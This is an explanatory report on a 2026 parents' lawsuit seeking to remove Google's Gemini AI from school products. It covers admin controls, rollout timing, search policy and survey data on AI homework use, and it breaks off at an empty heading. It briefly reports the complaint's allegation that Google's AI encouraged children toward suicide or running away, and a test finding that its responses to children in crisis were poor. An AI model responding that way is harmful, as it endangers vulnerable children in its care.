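# Parents' objections to compulsory classroom AI in the Google Gemini lawsuit

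## Who is suing Google, and what do they want?

On 1 December 2026, eight parents from eight US states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas, over artificial intelligence in the software that schools give to children. The suit concerns Gemini, Google's name for its AI models and for the chatbot and classroom features that run on them. The parents want a judge to make Google remove Gemini from its school products, or at least let schools and parents decide whether children use it. They do not ask for money.

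The suit came during a wider argument over AI in schools. In September, New York and Los Angeles, the country's two largest school districts, had paused student use of generative AI (software that composes text or images on request) for a year, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), an Associated Press story. In November, Google told schools that they could have its search engine only with its AI features. *Berkeley Parent Joins Fight to Keep Google's AI Out of Public School* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that more than 550 Google employees signed a petition against that condition.

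The parents opened the lawsuit with a 146-page complaint, which states their allegations. No court has tested any of them yet.

### The parties and their lawyers

According to Faisal's *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products* (2026), the parents are suing for themselves and for 11 children, who live in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana. The plaintiff from Berkeley, California, spoke anonymously to KQED for *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026) to avoid identifying a child who is also involved in the case.

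On the other side are Google LLC, its parent company Alphabet Inc., and DeepMind Technologies Limited, Alphabet's AI unit.

The eight parents filed a class action, a suit that a few plaintiffs bring on behalf of everyone in the same position. Their lawyers say they act for millions of American families, but unless a judge approves the class, the only plaintiffs are the eight parents and the children they represent.

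Four legal organisations brought the case, and each gives a short account of itself in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), the press release that announced it. McKool Smith is a large trial firm with more than 130 trial lawyers and an office in Marshall itself. It advertises 18 jury verdicts of nine figures. The other three specialise in technology companies:

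- Tech Justice Law combines lawsuits with advocacy. It helped to file the first cases over the chatbot made by Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters.
- The Social Media Victims Law Center, which dates from 2021, relies on product liability, the body of law that makes a manufacturer answer for a dangerous product.
- The EdTech Law Center, which dates from 2023, sues companies that sell technology to schools.

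Their backgrounds help explain why the suit's legal claims concern both civil rights and a defective product. In a press release, Meetali Jain, who directs Tech Justice Law, calls it "fundamentally" a civil rights case, about parents having a say in how their children grow up. The release also accuses Google of knowingly selling schools a defective product, the kind of accusation made in suits over faulty cars or toys.

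### What a pupil finds on a school Chromebook

A Chromebook is a low-cost laptop that runs Google's own operating system, built around the Chrome browser. Pupils sign in with a school account, find their assignments in Google Classroom, write them in Google Docs and look things up in Google Search. An administrator, the school or district employee who manages these accounts, decides which services pupils can use. Heise's *Secret browser monitoring of schoolchildren?*, an article about a separate privacy suit against Google, mentions around two dozen cloud services. GovTech, covering similar allegations, lists Gemini alongside Gmail and Chat as a core product of Workspace for Education, Google's package of online services for schools.

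The parents refer to the laptops, the browser, Search and the classroom software together as the "Suite of Education Products." Pupils encounter AI in several of these products.

The most obvious Gemini product is the chatbot, which writes a reply when a pupil types a question or pastes in an assignment. Google has also built Gemini into Classroom, where teachers set and collect work. In August, it said that Gemini was available there to many K-12 students (kindergarten to twelfth grade).

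Google Search has its own AI features, and blocking the Gemini website does not block them. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the ordinary results, so a pupil can get one without asking for it. AI Mode answers in conversation instead of listing links. The two features are separate. Los Angeles schools had disabled AI Mode on student devices by the start of this school year but turned off AI Overviews only in November, according to ABC News.

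The lawyers' complaint about "excessive AI access points" refers to this spread of features. The spread also affects the remedy, because an order covering only the chatbot would leave the summaries in Search in place.

### What the parents want the court to order

The parents are asking for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, rather than an award of money. They also want declaratory relief, a formal ruling on what the law requires of each side.

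The parents' main demand is that Google "eliminate" any access to Gemini across its suite of education products. Since they count Search as part of that suite, such an order would seem to cover AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as the chatbot. No administrator could then turn Gemini on for students, even in a district that wanted it.

If the court will not go that far, the parents ask for less drastic orders, 11 by Faisal's count. One group of orders would require Google to disable Gemini by default on school accounts and get verifiable parental consent before anyone switched it on. Google would have to be able to show that the consent came from a parent, not from the child or the school. Part of this is already in place. On 3 November, Google announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Search would stay off for K-12 accounts until an administrator turned them on (Ingham,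 2026, *Parents sue Google in Texas to strip AI features from school products*). The parents want their consent to be required as well as the administrator's.

Other fallback orders deal with Search. Google would have to let schools turn off its AI features and stop making access to Search depend on accepting AI. A district could then use the search engine without the AI summaries.

A switch that let schools turn off the AI features would not help a family whose district left them on. Requiring parental consent would help that family, but it would also prevent a district from adopting Gemini for every pupil on its own authority. News reports differ on who would have control under the alternative to removal. Maxwell describes a choice for parents, while Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes control for schools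 and parents. Faisal's account includes some fallback orders that would give control to schools and some that would give it to parents.

Faisal also reports that the complaint contains ten counts, or separate legal claims. They include:

- a claim under Section 1983, the US statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with state authority, based here on parents' right to due process;
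- product liability, for defective design and for failure to warn;
- negligence;
- invasion of privacy;
- a claim under California's law on companion chatbots;
- a claim under the Texas law against deceptive trade practices, for the Texas students only.

The figures of 11 children, 11 fallback orders and ten counts may not be exact. They come from Faisal's article in Paktechstan, a small technology outlet, and the article contains at least one mistake. It says Google had not yet responded to the suit, but the Associated Press had already published a statement from the company. The broad outline is better supported, since Bloomberg also reports that the parents are asking for removal or, failing that, control.

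### How many students the case concerns

The parents say that more than 150 million students worldwide use Google's products at school, and that about 35 million American children use its education suite for schoolwork. They also say that Chromebooks are in about 80% of US classrooms (ABC News; Maxwell) or 80% of US schools (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue Google to Block Gemini in School Education Products*, 2026), depending on the report.

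The claim that 80% of classrooms use Chromebooks is larger than the claim that 80% of schools do, because a school with one trolley of Chromebooks counts in full when the unit is the school. Heise gives a lower figure in its article on the privacy suit, with 70% of US schools using Chromebooks and Google's cloud services. Apart from the complaint, the Associated Press's own reporters describe Google as the dominant provider of technology to American classrooms and the Chromebook as the most widely used student laptop.

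The 35 million figure is better read as a rough ceiling on how many American children an order against Google could affect. It includes pupils whose districts have switched off the AI features, and presumably many who have the features but ignore them. None of these figures is a count of children who use Gemini. The worldwide figure has little bearing on the case, which the lawyers brought for American students and parents.

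### Google's first response

Google did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, but soon afterwards a spokesperson, whom Maxwell names as José Castañeda, gave a statement to other news organisations. The company said that it works with experts in child development and education, and that its tools are "designed to support classroom learning—not maximize screen time or engagement." It said that schools and educators control the technology in their classrooms and can, for example, manage access, set digital curfews and combat distractions. It also said that it aims to help students build understanding and critical thinking, and promised to review the claims in the suit.

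Google's reply is short and general, as first replies to lawsuits usually are. In it, Google leaves the decision to schools and educators and does not mention parents. Google could be right about the controls it gives schools and still not have answered a parent who objects to what the school chose.

Others are pressing Google over the same products, separately from the parents' Gemini lawsuit. A North Carolina family has sued the company over the months their daughter spent discussing suicide with its AI on a Chromebook. The privacy suit that Heise and GovTech describe is about the data Google collects from students, and Google has called the suit's allegations false. On the day the parents filed the Gemini lawsuit, dozens of members of Congress published a letter asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Google's AI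 practices in schools. Claims Journal quotes Chris Mufarrige, the commission's head of consumer protection, telling senators that the commission takes the issue "very, very seriously"; he would not say whether it had opened an investigation.

The parents' lawyers list seven kinds of harm in their press release, including physical, psychological and "self-actualization" harms, but most of the objections fall into four groups. The parents say that Gemini does the thinking that children should be learning to do at school, and that it endangers children's emotional health and safety, for instance by responding badly to a child who is thinking of suicide. They also object that Google is using classrooms to recruit lifelong customers, and that families cannot opt out of the AI once a school has accepted it.

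## How did Gemini become hard for schools to refuse?

The press release announcing the lawsuit calls Google's AI features in schools "compulsory." That could mean that pupils have to use Gemini, that they cannot avoid seeing what it writes, or that a school is worse off if it keeps Gemini out. These are separate claims, since a teacher can require a class to use a chatbot without any pressure from Google, and a child can see AI summaries every day without opening Gemini.

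Google's settings provide little evidence that pupils have to use Gemini. The claim about price is the best supported, because Google announced the price itself.

### What an administrator can turn off

Administrators manage settings on a web page called the Admin console. A school's accounts belong to organizational units, such as one school, one grade or all staff. The administrator can turn a service on for one unit and off for another, so a district could give Gemini to its high schools but not its elementary schools.

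Under a separate age setting, Google treats every account at a primary or secondary school as belonging to someone under 18 unless an administrator marks the user as an adult. Under-18 accounts cannot use certain services, such as Blogger and Google Pay, whatever the administrator chooses. Gemini is not one of those services, so the age setting alone will not keep a first-grader from using it. According to Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off*, the education version of the chatbot is open to users of all ages, though some features are for adults only.

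For the Gemini tab to appear in Classroom, Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom* sets these conditions:

- The pupil has the role of "Student" in Classroom.
- The "Gemini in Classroom" setting is on.
- At least one of two underlying services is on for that pupil. One is the Gemini app, which is the chatbot itself. The other is Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, which makes study guides and quizzes out of class materials.

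The tab disappears if both underlying services are off, even where the Classroom setting is on. A district can therefore avoid the Gemini chatbot by turning off those two services.

None of these settings requires a pupil to use the tab, but a teacher might. *Supporting students with connected AI tools for more personalized learning* (Kirtikar and Walport, 2026), written by two Google product managers, said that teachers would soon be able to assign a "study notebook," a set of lessons that Gemini builds around a pupil's quiz results. A pupil who got one for homework would have to use Gemini.

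Schools have less precise control once the chatbot is on. Torney, who runs AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, says in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that administrators cannot stop pupils from talking to it about personal or emotional matters. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families.

Blocking AI in Search was much harder. Before the November policy, schools could turn off "Search and Assistant" in the Admin console, but this only disconnected Search from the pupil's account. Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* says these users could still search much as a signed-out visitor would and get AI Overviews.

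In *Feature Request*, a post on a Google forum, a school administrator wrote that the school wanted to remove AI Mode. The administrator had already blocked the Gemini app, but pupils could reach similar chatbots through a button on every Google Search page, and Google's support staff confirmed that the console had no control for it. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* also reports that a school could restrict Gemini and enforce SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit material, while its pupils still received AI answers.

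The claim that pupils cannot avoid AI output was nearly true of Google Search. Pupils could scroll past an AI Overview, but neither they nor their schools could turn it off in Google's settings.

### The August rollout

The parents say Google brought Gemini to K-12 students in August without notifying families or schools. Google did give schools some notice, but it was short and easy to miss.

Until August, Gemini in Classroom was on by default only for students aged 18 and over. On 25 June, Kirtikar and Walport announced on Google's blog that it was coming to students of all ages. Their post also covered several other products, including practice tests for college admission, and gave no date for the change in Classroom. On 4 August, Google (2026) told administrators on its Workspace updates blog that the rollout would begin on 10 August on the web and a week later on mobile devices. This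 gave administrators at most six days to act before the web rollout, and neither post mentions telling parents.

The new feature was on by default, but pupils got the tab only if their administrator had already given them the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook. It stayed off where an administrator had turned off Gemini in Classroom for students.

Gemini became more closely tied to schoolwork in districts that had allowed it. Pupils could now pick an assignment and have Gemini load its title, instructions and the teacher's materials. With the Gemini app enabled, they would also see a "Learn with Gemini" option when they hovered over an assignment that was due soon. A district that was content to let pupils open a separate chatbot might still have had doubts about putting one beside their homework.

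Several administrators told the New York Times that they learned of the change only after it happened, Torney reports. Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, heard about it from a news story, according to *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026). Martin said that Gemini was off at the school because most teachers had no training in it. However, a photograph with the article shows Plymouth students trying the Gemini app under a teacher's supervision on 28 August, so it cannot have been off in every class.

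Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally set aside time to weigh a new feature before pupils get it. This time they had to decide almost immediately. Google says administrators can turn Gemini off whenever they like, which is true. It also says its June post gave schools time to prepare, but this claim is weaker because the post gave no date, and a school cannot plan much without one. Torney says Google had also announced a similar default for the 2025 school year and not gone through with it. That may have made the June post easier to ignore.

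Other companies are more cautious about school accounts. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, is off by default for elementary and secondary students, and an administrator can turn it on only for students 13 or older. Anthropic bars minors from using its chatbot, Claude. Jiang reports that Gemini is the only AI chatbot available to K-12 students of all ages.

Torney told Jiang that Google's rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission." That seems a fair description, because the off switch was no help to administrators who learned about the tab only afterwards.

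### Two large districts say no

Weeks after the rollout, New York and Los Angeles announced their one-year moratoriums on student use of generative AI. The bans differ in scope (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*). New York's covers elementary and middle schools but not high schools. Los Angeles bars all students from kindergarten through twelfth grade from using AI on school devices. Both districts said they would use the year to write AI policies.

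An administrator could enforce most of this by turning Gemini off, except in Search. For about the first two months of Los Angeles's moratorium, student devices still had AI Overviews, so a pupil who looked up a fact for homework could get an AI-written answer on a school laptop.

### What changes under the November policy

On 3 November, Google announced that it would reverse the August default, so administrators will have to turn on Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search one by one. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, set out the policy in a blog post. The change is not yet in force. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’*, gives the date as early next year, and LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives January.

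A school that turns Search on also gets the AI features. Otherwise, the announcement would have met much of the criticism from August. Ortutay and colleagues point out that the blog post did not state this link outright, but Phillips told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." He said students in schools that ban AI will see a message that Search is not available. At a briefing, he said schools uncomfortable with AI have "the choice to not have Search on at all."

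Google clarified on X that a school can leave Gemini and Gemini Notebook off and still have Search, according to LA School Report. AI Overviews and AI Mode would stay in Search. Some earlier coverage had made the condition sound broader. On the day of the announcement, McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* that schools restricting tools such as Gemini would also lose Search.

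A school can keep the search engine without accepting the Gemini chatbot, but it has to accept AI answers, which Torney describes as coming from a version of Gemini built into Search. This is one reason the two sides can describe the same policy so differently. The parents consider AI answers in Search to be Gemini in the classroom, while Gemini and Search are separate products in Google's list of settings.

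Google also plans to make Guided Learning the default in Search for schools. The feature takes pupils through a problem in steps instead of giving a quick answer. In late November, Ortutay and colleagues described it as a pilot that was not yet available, so districts may have to decide about the new Search with little chance to try it first.

### Google's case for "more choice"

Google says the policy gives schools "more choice, not less." It says it has heard parents' and teachers' worries about pupils using AI to avoid work, and that schools asked for control.

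This has some merit. A district that does nothing in January will have no Gemini, whereas in August it could have ended up with Gemini in Classroom if it had already allowed the app. Schools will also be able to turn off all of Google's AI in the Admin console. They couldn't under the old settings, because pupils could get AI Overviews even with the Search service switched off.

These schools want ordinary Search with the AI turned off, which Google does not offer. Its controls did not offer this before November either. Until now, a district with an AI ban could keep using Search and either put up with the AI summaries or try to block them itself. Under the new policy, from January, someone in the district will have to turn on a product that includes AI, against the district's own rule, or leave pupils without Google Search.

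Kamar Samuels, chancellor of New York City's schools, called this "an ultimatum" and said the school system would look at other options (Hunt, 2026, *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers*). On 11 November, protesters gathered outside Google offices. A photograph in Education Week's reprint of an Associated Press story shows students, teachers and parents at the Chicago protest.

Google employees objected too. Their petition, which EconoTimes links to the Alphabet Workers Union, asked the company's leaders to let schools turn off AI features "without disrupting their ability to use search as a whole." This was much the same as one of the parents' fallback demands. The petition also said that poor press coverage of the decision made Google "look like we're punishing schools for not using AI." At least some of the signers were probably worried about the company's reputation as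 well as about children.

### A district that wants search without AI

Suppose a district bans generative AI in its elementary and middle schools. It owns Chromebooks, runs its lessons through Classroom and Docs, and wants pupils to be able to search the web. From January, it will have several options, each with drawbacks.

A school could leave Search off. Classroom and Docs would still work, since the new defaults cover only Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Search. But pupils would lose the search engine most of them know, and teachers would have to rework any lesson that begins with a Google search. Some features of Google Scholar, which searches academic papers, might also stop working, because signing in to them currently depends on the Search setting.

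The district could turn Search on and keep the Gemini chatbot off. This takes the least work, but the district would break its own ban whenever an AI Overview appeared. If the new switches work by organizational unit, as the old ones do, the district could limit the problem by turning Search on only for its high schools, which New York's moratorium would allow but Los Angeles's would not.

The Los Angeles district could also change search engines. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that "we can change the default search engine literally overnight." That is plausible for the setting itself, since an administrator can change the default for every managed browser at once, but choosing a replacement would take longer. Other large search engines have also added AI answers, so the district would need to find one that lets schools turn them off, then check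 how well it filters explicit material. In late November, Ortutay and colleagues reported that schools were considering other search providers, but named no large district that had switched.

Some districts are considering dropping Google's products altogether, the same reporters say. That would be far more work than changing a search engine. Teachers would have to move their assignments and documents to another system, and a district leaving Google completely would also have to replace its Chromebooks. This work and expense would exist even if Google had never added AI to its products, but they help explain why a district might accept a condition on Search that it dislikes.

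Finally, the district could turn Search on and remove the AI answers itself, on the pupils' devices. Los Angeles has already done this.

### How Los Angeles removed the AI summaries

Los Angeles Unified has about half a million students. AI Mode was already off on their school devices, though staff could still use it. On Friday 13 November, members of Schools Beyond Screens LA, a parents' group that campaigns for limits on classroom technology, spoke at a meeting of the school board's AI committee. By Monday, AI Overviews was off too.

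The district did not announce the change. Bridie Lee, one of the group's leaders, called it "the talk of the playground." The group asked parents to film their children's laptop screens and received clips of Google results with no AI Overview. The district then confirmed the change to the group. In a statement, it said it had temporarily suspended the feature to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe."

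The district has not explained how it imposed the block. It says it regularly reviews its safeguards, including third-party tools, and Ortutay and colleagues think it probably used such a tool. Hunt reports that Google played no part and that the block covers "most" students. Hunt's article warrants some caution because it dates the change about two weeks too late.

Similar tools exist. Fairfax County in Virginia is among the districts that have reportedly developed plug-ins to remove AI summaries from Google results. Schools can also buy them. xFanatical sells Safe Doc, a browser extension that administrators can install through Google's console and set to disable AI Overviews and AI Mode, though nothing connects it to Los Angeles. Such extensions generally work in the pupil's browser, by hiding part of a page or blocking it from loading.

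Los Angeles pupils can evidently use Google without seeing AI-written answers, which are what the parents and districts mainly object to. This bears on Google's claim that it cannot take AI out of Search. A block on a laptop does not disprove that claim if Google means that AI now helps choose and rank the results, because that would still happen on Google's computers.

Google's help pages also suggest that school Search can work without AI answers. Before the November policy, Google's guide to age settings said that AI Overviews were available to under-18 school accounts "in some countries and territories." Pupils in other countries presumably signed in to Google and got results without the summaries. Google ran its search engine for more than two decades before adding them. Unless something fundamental has changed since then, keeping AI answers in school Search looks more like a product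 decision than a technical necessity.

A block that a school has to maintain is still a poor substitute for a switch provided by Google. If Google changes the layout of its results page, an extension that relies on the old layout can stop working without warning. The extension also works only in browsers where the school has installed it. A pupil who does homework on a phone will see whatever Google shows everyone else, and Martin says nearly all the students at Plymouth can already reach Gemini that way.

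There is also little evidence yet on how well the Los Angeles block works. The public evidence consists of the parents' clips and the district's confirmation, and includes no test of how often a summary gets through. Lee said the group did not know how long the district meant to keep the block in place. The block may face its first serious test in January, when Google starts to change Search for schools.

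## What do the plaintiff parents say happened to their children?

The public knows very little yet about any one child in the case. At most two of the eight plaintiffs have given press interviews, speaking anonymously to protect their families, and they talked more about what AI is doing to schools than about particular events at home. A parent from Berkeley spoke to KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, and a mother spoke to Bloomberg. They may be the same person, since Bloomberg did not say where the mother lives and KQED did not say whether the parent is a mother or a father.

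### The Berkeley parent

The parent told KQED that the past year had brought "an explosive increase in the use of generative AI tools" in the district and its classrooms. The parent said teachers have had to "play Whack-a-Mole" with AI features that Google turns on in the Chromebooks the district issues.

In the published remarks, the parent does not say which AI features kept popping up on pupils' screens or how teachers responded. The description fits the August rollout of Gemini in Classroom, which added a new tab. But if Berkeley had turned off both the Gemini app and Gemini Notebook, its pupils never got that tab, and the features were probably in Search.

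The parent is also concerned about "our kids being used as guinea pigs for untested technologies." In Tech Justice Law's press release, Julie Liddell, who founded the EdTech Law Center, similarly objects to children becoming "test subjects for Big Tech." Google would dispute the word "untested." According to Education Week (2026), the company argues that the Gemini tab in Classroom reflects effective teaching practices and online safety measures. Even if that is true, nobody can have tested the effects of using a chatbot from kindergarten to graduation, because no child has yet done so.

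The parent's main objection is that pupils should think through difficult problems and learn from their mistakes, but instead they get "a nearly omniscient tool that does their work for them." Maxwell also quotes the parent calling it "a technology that functions as their brain."

KQED reports that the parent has seen these tools detract from their children's education. This is the closest either interview comes to describing harm to a particular child, but KQED gives no example and does not state the child's grade, the subject or what the child stopped being able to do.

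According to Education Week, Google answers this objection by saying that the Gemini tab lets pupils do work grounded in their course materials. That is unlikely to reassure the Berkeley parent, because a chatbot with access to the teacher's instructions can do the assignment better as well as explain it better.

### What Berkeley Unified told families

The parent also complained that the school district, Berkeley Unified, had assured families that pupils could not reach the Gemini website but had not explained that pupils could still get AI answers through Google Search.

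By the parent's account, the district's assurance was accurate but incomplete, and few parents would have noticed the omission. A family could reasonably have concluded from the message that the school laptop had no AI on it.

Berkeley Unified had no setting to turn off AI Overviews, but it could have told families about them. Parents might then have talked to their children about the summaries, or asked teachers to suggest other places to look things up.

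The district may not have meant to mislead anyone. Administrators elsewhere learned of Google's changes late, and whoever wrote Berkeley's message may not have realised that the block did not affect Search. The district did not respond to KQED's request for comment, and news reports do not reproduce the message, so the public has only the parent's version. The message's wording and date would settle much of this if the lawsuit made them public.

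Berkeley Unified is not a defendant. In a passage of the complaint that Claims Journal quotes, the parents accuse Google of "abusing the trust of school districts," which implies that districts were wronged too. This is slightly at odds with the Berkeley account, in which the district itself gave families incomplete information. Both could be true if Google had left the district poorly informed, much as the parents allege it did in August. Google could reply that its help pages mentioned AI Overviews and that the school was responsible for telling families.

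Opinion within Berkeley's schools is also more divided than the interview suggests. Berkeleyside's *How should AI be used in Berkeley schools?*, an undated story written with Berkeley High's student newspaper, reports that the district was still developing guidelines and had no outright ban or detailed policy, so teachers and students had to decide for themselves. Some teachers worried about cheating, weaker critical thinking and privacy, while others feared that students who did not adapt to AI would be unprepared for college or work. Students said AI could be a valuable "study-buddy" but acknowledged that people could use it irresponsibly.

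Under an arrangement like that, two pupils at the same school could have very different experiences depending on their teachers, so one family's account is weak evidence of what other pupils experienced, even in Berkeley.

### A local request for a moratorium

On 9 November, six days after Google announced its new policy, a parents' group called Berkeley Unplugged asked the district for a moratorium on AI tools that students use themselves. Teachers could presumably still have used AI to plan lessons. The group is a local chapter of Schools Beyond Screens, the movement whose Los Angeles members had campaigned against AI Overviews.

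On its website, Berkeley Unplugged presents itself as a way for families to act together, so that no child is the only one without a smartphone. It says its goal "isn't to tell anyone how to parent." Its case for acting together is stronger for school software than for phones, because parents can refuse to buy a phone but cannot decide by themselves what runs on a school-owned laptop.

In its request, the group cited a July report from Common Sense Media, whose testers got homework answers from Google's AI search features in all 180 of their tests. The report also faulted the features' responses to children in crisis. The homework result supports the Berkeley parent on one point, because it suggests that a pupil whose school had blocked the Gemini site could still get homework answers from the search bar. But the tests did not measure how many pupils in Berkeley were asking for such answers.

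Neither KQED nor Maxwell reports a decision from the district or says whether the plaintiff belongs to the group. Even if the district had agreed, it would have had to deal with Search separately, as Los Angeles did.

A moratorium would stop every pupil in Berkeley from using AI at school, including those whose parents welcome it. The parents' fallback demand in the lawsuit, a requirement for parental consent, would let those families opt in.

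### The mother who bought a Chromebook

The mother who spoke to Bloomberg said she had tried to keep her son away from screens, but eventually bought a Chromebook so he could do his homework online. She is now trying to stop him from relying on AI to complete it. She said that strong relationships between parent and child, and between teacher and student, depend on trust. She wonders what will happen to her relationship with her son if she has to "monitor every single keystroke."

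Unlike the harm the Berkeley parent describes, this one comes from guarding a child against AI, and a family could suffer it even if the child never used AI. A parent can't tell from a finished essay who wrote it, so to be sure, they have to watch the boy write or check up on him afterwards. If he has done the work honestly, the checking may feel like an accusation.

The mother describes something she is trying to prevent, and Bloomberg's story does not report that her son has ever handed in work done by AI. It also does not give his age, include anything his school told her, or identify the AI she has in mind, which could be Gemini or another company's chatbot.

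Because the laptop is his mother's, the controls that apply also depend on how the boy signs in. The school's settings for his school account would generally apply at home too, but if he used a personal account, she would have to rely on parental controls. An order limited to Google's education products might therefore relieve her of only part of the monitoring, since her son could still open a chatbot from a personal account or on a phone.

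Her account shows why telling parents to keep a child off the computer is poor advice. She reluctantly bought the Chromebook for schoolwork. If teachers set homework online, a family that avoids screens has to start using them or let the child fall behind. Google shares responsibility for that pressure with the school, which chose to put the homework online.

### The other families

None of the plaintiffs in the other seven states appears to have given a published account, unless Bloomberg's interviewee is one of them. News coverage has not reported their children's ages, how their schools use Gemini, whether any of these parents asked a school to exempt a child, or what the school replied. The Berkeley and Bloomberg accounts do not mention such a request either.

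In the press release, the lawyers write about harm to "an entire generation of children" but don't tell any individual child's story. The 146-page complaint may include much more detail, since a complaint normally introduces each plaintiff and explains how the defendant injured them. But reporters have mostly quoted its general allegations. The most serious, quoted by Bloomberg, is that Google's AI products have encouraged children to kill themselves or run away from home. The quoted passage does not identify the children, and neither interviewee describes anything like this.

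The missing details could greatly affect how strong each family's objection looks. A six-year-old who first used Gemini in Classroom in August has a different complaint from a 17-year-old who sees AI summaries in Search. New York City's school district has already paused student use of generative AI in elementary schools, but the New York plaintiff's child may have no such protection if they attend school elsewhere in the state.

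### What parents are in a position to know

Parents can see their child's screen and homework, and they receive the school's messages, so they are good witnesses to these things. Google's help pages support what the Berkeley parent said about Search.

The parents' accounts are weaker evidence of how common the harm is. The eight plaintiffs felt strongly enough to sue, and parents who like Gemini, or have never noticed it, had no reason to join them. Even if all eight accounts are detailed and accurate, they don't show whether these children are typical of the millions who use Google's products at school.

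It is even harder for parents to establish that Gemini caused a child's difficulties. A child who gives up quickly on math problems may have got used to asking Gemini, but could also be distracted by a phone, struggling with a new teacher or using another chatbot at home. Parents cannot see how the same child would have done without AI. Finding out requires comparing similar pupils who did and did not have the tool.

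## Does classroom AI weaken learning?

The parents allege that pupils can have Gemini do their assignments and so get less practice in thinking for themselves. According to EconoTimes, the complaint refers to both critical and analytical thinking. Rogelberg quotes a passage in which the parents also accuse Google of "irreparably damaging the education and well-being of youth in American schools."

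Gemini would weaken learning in this way only if it gave pupils answers good enough to hand in and pupils used them instead of working the problems out. Pupils would also have to practise less as a result, which they wouldn't if they spent the time saved on something harder. The lost practice would then have to make them worse at solving later problems without the AI.

Meltzer (2026) writes in *Facing a backlash to AI in schools, Google promises changes* that a student can ask a chatbot for the volume of a cylinder or the causes of the Civil War and get a full, mostly correct answer. Kevin McKee, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Meltzer that companies train AI models by default to do the work for the user, whereas "students need to do the work themselves in order to learn." The parents would agree, but they and Google disagree about how much learning pupils are losing and whether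 a better-designed Gemini would fix it.

### Offloading and cheating

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to a tool. A shopping list offloads memory and a calculator offloads arithmetic. This is often sensible. Using a calculator in a physics lesson gives a pupil less practice in arithmetic but leaves more time for the physics. In a lesson on long division, however, the calculator does the work the pupil is there to learn.

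A chatbot can do much more of a pupil's work than a calculator can, including choosing the method, making the argument and wording the answer. Teachers assign an essay on the causes of the Civil War so that pupils will weigh those causes against each other, which a pupil who gets the essay from Gemini doesn't have to do.

According to EconoTimes, the complaint mentions offloading and cheating together, but a pupil can do either without the other. Cheating means breaking a rule about who does the work. If a teacher lets the class plan an essay with Gemini, pupils who do so break no rule, but they get no practice in planning. A pupil who uses a banned chatbot to test herself on French verbs is breaking a rule, even though she does all the remembering herself.

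Schools can respond to cheating with clearer rules and more writing in class. But only about one in three middle and high school students told RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, that their school had a schoolwide rule on using AI for homework, K-12 Dive reports. Some of the others may have had rules from individual teachers.

Rules against cheating don't prevent offloading that a teacher allows. The parents' case against Google also seems stronger on offloading than on cheating. Google can reasonably say that honesty is a matter for pupils and schools, but it decides how Gemini responds when a child pastes in an assignment.

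### The rise in AI homework

The parents say the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) gives the same figures and attributes them to RAND's American Youth Panel, a nationally representative survey. RAND surveyed 1,214 people and published the results on 17 March 2026, according to MeriTalk SLG.

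The figures are real, but they include college students, who are not part of the lawsuit. RAND's separate results for schools, reported by K-12 Dive, show use rising from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers and from 49% to 63% among high schoolers. Because the combined figure was 62%, use among college students was almost certainly higher than among high schoolers. The complaint's numbers overstate how common AI use for homework is in middle school, where most pupils were not using it in December. Use grew at least as fast in schools as in the whole sample, so the numbers do not exaggerate the growth.

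The Pew Research Center got a similar result when it surveyed 1,458 American teenagers and their parents between 25 September and 9 October 2025. It found that 54% of the teenagers used AI for help with schoolwork (Angelo, 2026, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*).

These surveys are weaker evidence about Google because they count the use of any AI, including ChatGPT, on any device. RAND's second round also came eight months before Google turned on Gemini in Classroom by default for pupils under 18, so the August rollout cannot explain the rise. At most, the rollout made AI easier to reach for pupils who were already adopting it quickly.

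"Using AI for homework" also covers very different habits. One pupil asks for an explanation of fractions and then does the worksheet, while another photographs the worksheet and copies the answers. In two other national surveys, Britebound, a nonprofit that helps students plan for life after school, questioned 3,000 people aged 13 to 18 in late 2025, and Common Sense Media questioned 1,017 teenagers the following spring. Education Week's first takeaway from these surveys was that teenagers use AI to get direct answers to homework. That supports the parents' claim that pupils take the answers when they can, although the surveys rely on teenagers' own accounts.

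In RAND's surveys, the share of students who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67% over ten months, according to the California School Boards Association's blog post *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. Among students who did not use AI, the share was 78%. Concern grew especially fast in middle school, from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December, Education Week reports.

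These answers don't measure critical thinking. Teenagers hear adults say that AI is bad for their minds, and those who believe it may avoid AI, which would explain the higher figure among non-users. But use and worry rose together. Many pupils evidently keep using a tool they think is bad for them, perhaps because the homework counts towards a grade and their classmates use it too. Telling pupils about the risk may therefore not be enough to change what they do.

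### Test scores in New York, Boston and Denver

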